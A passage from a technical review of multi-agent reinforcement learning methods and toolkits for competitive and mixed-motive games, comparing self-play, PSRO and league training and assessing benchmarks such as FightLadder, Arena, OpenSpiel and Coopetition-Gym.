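The simplest method is independent learning, in which each player runs an ordinary single-agent algorithm, such as PPO, and treats the other player as part of the environment. In competitive games, the players' policies can cycle. In rock-paper-scissors, for example, a player who faces rock learns paper, the opponent then learns scissors, and the first player learns rock. Each new policy beats the last but is just as easy to beat. In a variant called two-timescale learning, one player learns much more slowly than the other. Under mild assumptions, policy-gradient learners trained this way provably reach a Nash equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games.

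Other methods keep a pool of earlier policies and train each new one against a mixture of them. If the opponent's pool contains $\nu_1, \nu_2, \ldots$ and the learner meets $\nu_k$ with probability $\rho_k$, the new policy $\pi$ should maximise

$$\sum_k \rho_k\, u(\pi, \nu_k)$$

where $u$ is the learner's expected payoff. The pseudocode in Ding's thesis uses one loop for self-play, fictitious self-play and double oracle, the method on which PSRO builds, and changes only the probabilities.

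| Method | Opponents the learner meets |
|---|---|
| Self-play | Always the latest policy |
| Fictitious self-play | All policies in the pool, equally often |
| PSRO | A mixture that is a Nash equilibrium among the policies in the pool |
| League training | A mixture that depends on the learner's role and its past results |

Fictitious self-play breaks the cycle because a new policy has to do well against old opponents too. If both players in rock-paper-scissors share a pool that starts with rock, and ties between best responses are broken by switching moves, the next five policies are paper, paper, scissors, scissors and scissors. An opponent who knows the mixture of policies in the pool can gain 1/2 per game when the pool has two policies, 1/3 when it has three, and still 1/6 when it has six.

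PSRO needs fewer policies in this game. It plays all the policies in the pool against each other, records the results in a payoff table and computes a Nash equilibrium of that table. It then trains a best response to the equilibrium mixture, adds that response to the pool and repeats. Starting from rock, it adds paper. Paper beats rock, so the equilibrium is now to always play paper, and the next best response is scissors. With all three moves in the pool, the equilibrium plays each a third of the time, and no opponent can gain anything against it.

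Both methods produce a mixture, meaning that the player draws one policy from the pool before each game and uses it throughout. In two-player zero-sum games, the mixture's exploitability falls to zero as the pool grows, provided that every best response is exact. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, warn that this can take many rounds, and each round requires solving an entire reinforcement learning problem.

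NFSP, a neural version of fictitious self-play, avoids storing the pool. According to *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in OpenSpiel* (2021), it trains one network to respond to the opponents and another to imitate the player's average past behaviour.

Fictitious self-play also spends time on opponents that are too weak or too strong to teach the learner much, as *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out. Prioritised fictitious self-play picks difficult opponents more often. One rule makes the probability of meeting an opponent proportional to the learner's chance of failing to beat it. A learner that beats three opponents 90, 50 and 20 per cent of the time would meet them in 7, 36 and 57 per cent of its games.

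League training, which DeepMind used for its StarCraft II program AlphaStar, combines this idea with specialised opponents. Main agents train against themselves and against earlier versions of every agent in the population. Main exploiters look for weaknesses in the main agents, and league exploiters look for weaknesses in the whole population. The exploiters don't need to be good all-round players, because they only have to expose flaws that the main agents then learn to fix.

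### The Street Fighter experiment

Li and colleagues built FightLadder to supply these methods and evaluation tools. It supports five fighting games, but their main experiments used Street Fighter II, with both players controlling the same character. The agents received small images of the screen. All five methods used PPO with the same settings and started from a policy trained against the game's hardest built-in opponent.

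To calculate the Elo ratings, the researchers took ten of the best agents from each method, five for each side of the screen, and put them in one population with the built-in opponents. To measure exploitability, they froze each method's highest-rated agent and trained a new PPO agent to beat it, in three separate runs. The score is the new agent's win rate, so a perfect policy would score about 0.5 instead of 0. Each cell below gives the left-hand player's result first.

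| Method | Training steps (millions) | Best Elo | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent PPO | 46 / 46 | 1082 / 1164 | 0.96 / 0.91 |
| Two-timescale | 51 / 46 | 1080 / 919 | 0.96 / 0.90 |
| Fictitious self-play | 262 / 244 | 1079 / 1150 | 1.00 / 0.95 |
| PSRO | 176 / 161 | 1262 / 1517 | 0.97 / 0.88 |
| League training | 647 / 630 | 1682 / 1503 | 0.94 / 0.94 |
| Built-in opponent | – | 1395 / 1541 | – |

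League training took about 14 times as many steps as independent PPO and produced much higher Elo ratings, but more training did not always help. Fictitious self-play used more than five times as many steps as independent PPO and ended with almost the same ratings. On the right-hand side, PSRO slightly outscored league training with about a quarter of the steps. Independent PPO stopped early because its ratings had levelled off.

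Based on the ratings, the best left-hand league agent would beat the right-hand built-in opponent about 69 per cent of the time, while PSRO's best left-hand agent would do so 17 per cent of the time. Most of the other trained agents also rated below the built-in opponents.

League training is the best method on the left and PSRO the best on the right by both Elo and exploitability, but the rest of the two rankings mostly differ. On the right, two-timescale learning has the lowest Elo by a wide margin and the second-best exploitability. League training is rated almost 600 points higher there, yet opponents trained against it win slightly more often. These differences in exploitability are small and come from only three runs, so their order may be partly due to chance. The clearer result is that agents with much higher tournament ratings were still almost as easy to beat for opponents trained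 against them. The trained agents' ratings span 763 points, while their exploitability scores all lie between 0.88 and 1.00.

People could beat the agents too. Li and colleagues found that a defensive posture combined with well-timed low kicks worked fairly consistently.

The test may be unfair to fictitious self-play and PSRO, however, because it used a single agent from each method, while their guarantees apply to the mixture of policies. In rock-paper-scissors, no opponent can beat PSRO's final mixture on average, but the right reply beats any single policy in the pool every game. Training the new PPO agent against the whole mixture would show how much of the measured exploitability came from testing a single policy.

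### What the platforms and libraries include

The table compares five of the nine platforms from the complaint with several algorithm libraries. Its entries for MAgent, DMLab2D, SMARTS, MATE and MARLlib follow Li and colleagues. The OpenSpiel entry describes the library as of October 2019. A dash means that the comparison does not establish whether the toolkit has that item.

| Toolkit | Payoff types | Algorithms supplied | Evaluation supplied |
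|---|---|---|---|
| MAgent | General, mostly battles | Some baselines | – |
| DMLab2D, SMARTS, MATE | General | – | – |
| Arena | Cooperative, competitive and mixed | Independent PPO, self-play, population-based training and two methods with centralised critics | Rank among 100 trained agents or teams per game |
| EPyMARL | Cooperative | MAPPO, QMIX, MAA2C and others | Average return over test episodes |
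| MARLlib | Mainly cooperative | MAPPO, MADDPG, VDN and others | – |
| BenchMARL | General, including MPE and Melting Pot tasks | Standard cooperative methods | – |
| JaxMARL | Cooperative and competitive, through its version of MPE | – | – |
| PyMARLzoo+ | All types in PettingZoo, plus other cooperative tasks | Eleven cooperative methods | Average return and training time |
| OpenSpiel | Zero-sum, cooperative and general-sum | Fictitious play, NFSP, PSRO and many others | Exploitability and α-Rank |

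Li and colleagues' own comparison of platforms is less severe than their complaint. It lists baselines for MPE, MAgent, Arena and Neural MMO, but none for PettingZoo's Atari games or the team game Pommerman. The dispute is therefore whether those baselines suited competitive play and were extensive enough. The comparison does not cover DMLab2D, SMARTS or MATE, so it cannot settle the question for them. The complaint about evaluation tools is also too broad for Neural MMO, whose developers were already using tournaments and skill ratings in 2021.

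PyMARLzoo+ (2025), for example, connects EPyMARL's learning code to every PettingZoo task, including the competitive ones, but its eleven algorithms all come from research on cooperation. A researcher can load many more competitive games with it but still has to find PSRO or league training elsewhere.

#### Arena

*Arena* (Song, Wojcicki and colleagues, 2019) is the clearest counterexample on Li and colleagues' list. It has 35 games and five baselines, two of which, self-play and population-based training, are suited to opposed players. The researchers also released the 100 best agents or teams they could train for each game, so that others could rank a new agent against the same population.

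Users can change how the players' interests relate by arranging the players in a tree and choosing a reward rule for each group. In the game Crossroads, agents must cross a junction. When each agent was rewarded only for its own speed, they rushed forward and blocked the middle. When everyone's reward depended on the last agent to arrive, they learned to wait for each other. When two teams raced, each learned to send one agent to block the other team while its teammates crossed.

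Song and colleagues trained agents in Crossroads and in a box-pushing race between teams. The reward curves were very noisy because the opponents kept changing, but the agents' ranks in the fixed population differed clearly between methods. Ranking agents this way avoids the ambiguity that Baker and colleagues found in reward curves for Hide-and-Seek.

An agent can rank first against a fixed population of 100 opponents and still lose to one trained specifically against it. Song and colleagues planned to add stronger agents over time, which keeps the test useful but means ranks from different versions can't be compared. Arena had no PSRO or league training, so the complaint that toolkits lack extensive baselines is partly fair even for it.

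#### OpenSpiel

*OpenSpiel* is a stronger counterexample, although Li and colleagues did not include it in their list of general platforms. By October 2019 it had more than 20 games and supplied fictitious play, NFSP, PSRO and counterfactual regret minimisation. The last of these lowers a player's regret separately at each decision and is a standard way to solve poker games. For evaluation, it included exact best responses, exploitability and α-Rank.

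Most of its games are board games, card games or small grid worlds. It therefore suits researchers who study game theory in compact games, but not those who want agents to learn from video or control bodies in a physical simulation. Li and colleagues built FightLadder to offer richer games than these while using less computing power than StarCraft II.

Rudolph and colleagues found that few public tools, even in OpenSpiel, could calculate exact exploitability in large games. They released such calculations for five games, including versions of Hex and noughts and crosses in which players cannot see each other's moves. Each game has between 6 and 27 million information states, meaning distinct combinations of what a player has seen and done. Calculating exploitability takes less than two minutes on ordinary hardware.

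Recent research on PSRO often still relies on smaller games. *Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (2026) uses OpenSpiel's versions of two simplified poker games, the card game Goofspiel, and Liar's Dice with one three-sided die per player. Rudolph and colleagues object that such games test whether an algorithm can learn very precise play in a few situations it meets repeatedly. In large games, an agent has to play well in situations it has never seen.

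New competitive benchmarks have started to include more baselines. *VGC-Bench* (2025), for competitive Pokémon, has eleven reference agents. Three use hand-written rules, one uses a language model and one imitates recorded play. Another three learn from scratch, one each by self-play, fictitious play and double oracle. The last three use the same methods but start from the imitation agent. This is close to what Li and colleagues asked for, though only for one kind of game.

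### When the baselines are weak

An algorithm for competitive games is not necessarily a good reference point just because a toolkit supplies it. Rudolph and colleagues tested NFSP, PSRO and two other specialised methods against three general policy-gradient methods, including PPO in ordinary self-play. Researchers had long considered policy-gradient methods unsuitable for games with hidden information because simple self-play can cycle.

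The experiments tested 50 combinations of settings for each of seven algorithms in each of five games, with three runs per combination. The best five combinations for each algorithm and game then got ten more runs each. The 7,000 runs took more than 345,000 processor hours. None of the specialised methods outperformed the policy-gradient methods. PSRO did poorly in three games, and in a fourth game it found an equilibrium in only some runs.

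The explanation may lie in how these methods update a policy. One of them, magnetic mirror descent, chooses the next policy by maximising

$$\sum_a \pi(a)\,q(a) - \alpha\, D(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}}) - \frac{D(\pi, \pi_t)}{\eta}$$

The first term favours actions $a$ with a high estimated value $q(a)$. The second keeps the policy close to a fixed reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often one that chooses at random. The third limits how far the new policy moves from the current policy $\pi_t$. $D$ measures how much two policies differ, and $\alpha$ and $\eta$ control the strength of the last two terms. In rock-paper-scissors, the second term pulls the players back towards equal probabilities whenever their strategies start to cycle.

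PPO can do much the same with a bonus for randomness and a limit on each update. But researchers usually use a small bonus in single-agent work, and Rudolph and colleagues suspect that the values tested in earlier comparisons were too small. They add that researchers may have tuned PPO less carefully because they expected it to fail.

FightLadder's comparison may have had this problem, because Li and colleagues set PPO's randomness bonus to zero. Independent PPO might do better in Street Fighter with different settings, but the settings that work in noughts and crosses with hidden moves may not work in an image-based fighting game, which is very different.

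Rudolph and colleagues caution that four of their five games are similar, that they tested only the original versions of NFSP and PSRO, and that the specialised methods might improve with more training or different settings. Their experiment is strong evidence for including a tuned PPO in the comparison, but weaker evidence that PSRO is a poor method in general.

Cooperative research has a related problem. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis and colleagues, 2025) tested eleven methods on new cooperative tasks. Several had achieved leading results in StarCraft battles or simulated football, where a team of learning agents plays against fixed computer opponents. Three of these, EOI, EMC and MASER, did worse than standard methods on most of the new tasks, even though they were designed to help agents explore.

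In one task, seven agents search a 30-by-30 grid for food, which some of them have to collect together. MAA2C, a standard actor-critic method, scored 0.71. EOI, which is built on MAA2C, scored 0.04, MASER 0.01 and EMC 0. In a cooking game where two agents work in separate areas, MAA2C scored 488 and EOI scored 1.6. The more elaborate methods could also be slow to train. In a robot warehouse, EMC took 19 days on average, compared with nine hours for MAA2C.

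Two methods designed to improve exploration, MASER and CDS, were exceptions. MASER did best in the easier of two tasks in which agents unlock rooms by standing on pressure plates, and CDS was among the best in the warehouse and in MPE's Spread. Papadopoulos and colleagues used settings from the original papers and did not tune each method extensively for the new tasks, so some of the poor scores may reflect unsuitable settings. Even so, a method that does best in StarCraft is not necessarily a strong baseline elsewhere, and users of cooperative toolkits still have to check which of the many algorithms supplied should be the standard.

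### Coopetition-Gym and mixed-motive games

FightLadder does not address mixed-motive games, which Li and colleagues leave to future work. Pant and Yu released Coopetition-Gym in May 2026 to supply baselines for such games. It has twenty games with two to six players, including four based on real business relationships, such as Samsung and Sony's joint venture to make LCD panels.

In every game, players choose how much to cooperate, and the rules determine each player's payoff $\pi_i$. The reward used for learning is a separate choice. A player can receive only its own payoff, the average payoff of all players, or an "integrated" reward that includes part of the others' payoffs:

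$$U_i = \pi_i + \sum_{j \ne i} D_{ij}\,\pi_j + M_i$$

The number $D_{ij}$, between 0 and 1, measures how much player $i$ depends on player $j$, and $M_i$ covers other effects, such as trust. In the joint venture, Sony's dependence on Samsung is 0.86 and Samsung's on Sony is 0.64. If Sony earned 10 and Samsung 20, and $M_i$ were zero, Sony's integrated reward would be 27.2 and Samsung's 26.4. Under the average reward, each would get 15.

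This lets researchers test whether an algorithm's rank depends on the reward rather than the game. However, changing the reward also changes the players' interests, and giving every player the average reward makes the game fully cooperative.

Pant and Yu count 126 reference algorithms, but 101 of these choose the same level of cooperation at every step. Only 16 learn, and these include independent PPO, self-play, and fictitious co-play, which trains an agent with saved versions of its partners. None uses PSRO or league training. Two more policies follow simple rules, and the remaining seven are "oracles", reference policies calculated from game theory.

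The oracles are the most unusual part of the package. Some games have two, a lower one based on equilibrium and an upper one based on what the players could achieve by cooperating. An algorithm's score is its percentage gap from the oracle. If the lower oracle earns 50 and the upper one 80, an agent that earns 65 is 30 per cent above the first and about 19 per cent below the second. These percentages are more informative than the raw return. But the upper oracle is not a true maximum, because Pant and Yu allow for learned policies that exceed it. The oracle also depends on someone's choice of which equilibrium or social goal it should represent.

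The package also includes a behavioural audit, which checks whether a player can gain at its partners' expense by cooperating less. In one part of the audit, every algorithm got identical results because the test uses fixed actions instead of the trained policies. That part therefore measures how easy the game makes exploitation, not how well an agent resists it.

In the reference experiments, independent learners matched or beat methods with centralised critics in games about trust and reciprocity, but did worse in games about coordination and free-riding. A single set of baselines for all mixed-motive games could therefore favour one family of algorithms, depending on the games included.

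### Why competitive baselines are scarcer

Cooperative toolkits have an advantage because a shared reward gives the whole team one score. Two laboratories running the same task can compare average returns without exchanging agents. This helps explain why EPyMARL and its successors grew around cooperative methods. Agents from different training runs can still fail to coordinate with each other, but researchers can publish a team's return without testing for that.

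Competitive games need a supply of opponents. Arena has 100 agents or teams for each of its 35 games, and all 3,500 have to keep working as the software changes. Rudolph and colleagues note that researchers have not agreed on a common set of opponents for large games, so results from different papers cannot be compared directly. Many projects build their own opponents. *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), for instance, trains a racing agent against about 55 of its own earlier versions three-quarters of the time, and otherwise against a league of 20 fixed policies, four of which learned only to drive fast laps and ignore other racers.

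The amount of computing required also matters, particularly for league training. PSRO must also fill in a payoff table, and a pool of 20 policies per side already has 400 pairings. But computing requirements cannot fully explain the omissions, because a toolkit can include an algorithm's code without running it at full scale. OpenSpiel has supplied PSRO since 2019, while Pant and Yu spent $10,500 on computing for their reference experiments and still left it out.

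Two-player zero-sum games have had a clear target since 1928, yet their toolkits also lagged behind, so the lack of an agreed target explains less about purely competitive games than about mixed-motive ones. The work of maintaining opponents and the cost of training better explain the lag in purely competitive games.

Adding the missing algorithms would not be enough for mixed-motive games. Suppose PSRO starts the stag hunt with a pool that contains only hare. The best response to hare is hare, so PSRO stops at once with a NashConv of 0. If the pool contains only stag, PSRO stops at stag for the same reason. The algorithm works correctly in both cases, but the starting pool determines whether the hunters get 3 or 4.

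PSRO also needs a rule for weighting the policies in its pool. *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) compares a new rule with five existing ones, including equal weights, Nash equilibrium and α-Rank, by measuring exploitability after 100 rounds in small poker and dice games. In the stag hunt, once both stag and hare are in the pool, different rules can favour different equilibria, and exploitability can't distinguish them because it is zero at each one. A toolkit for mixed-motive games would therefore have to specify which equilibrium to aim for as well as supply the algorithm.
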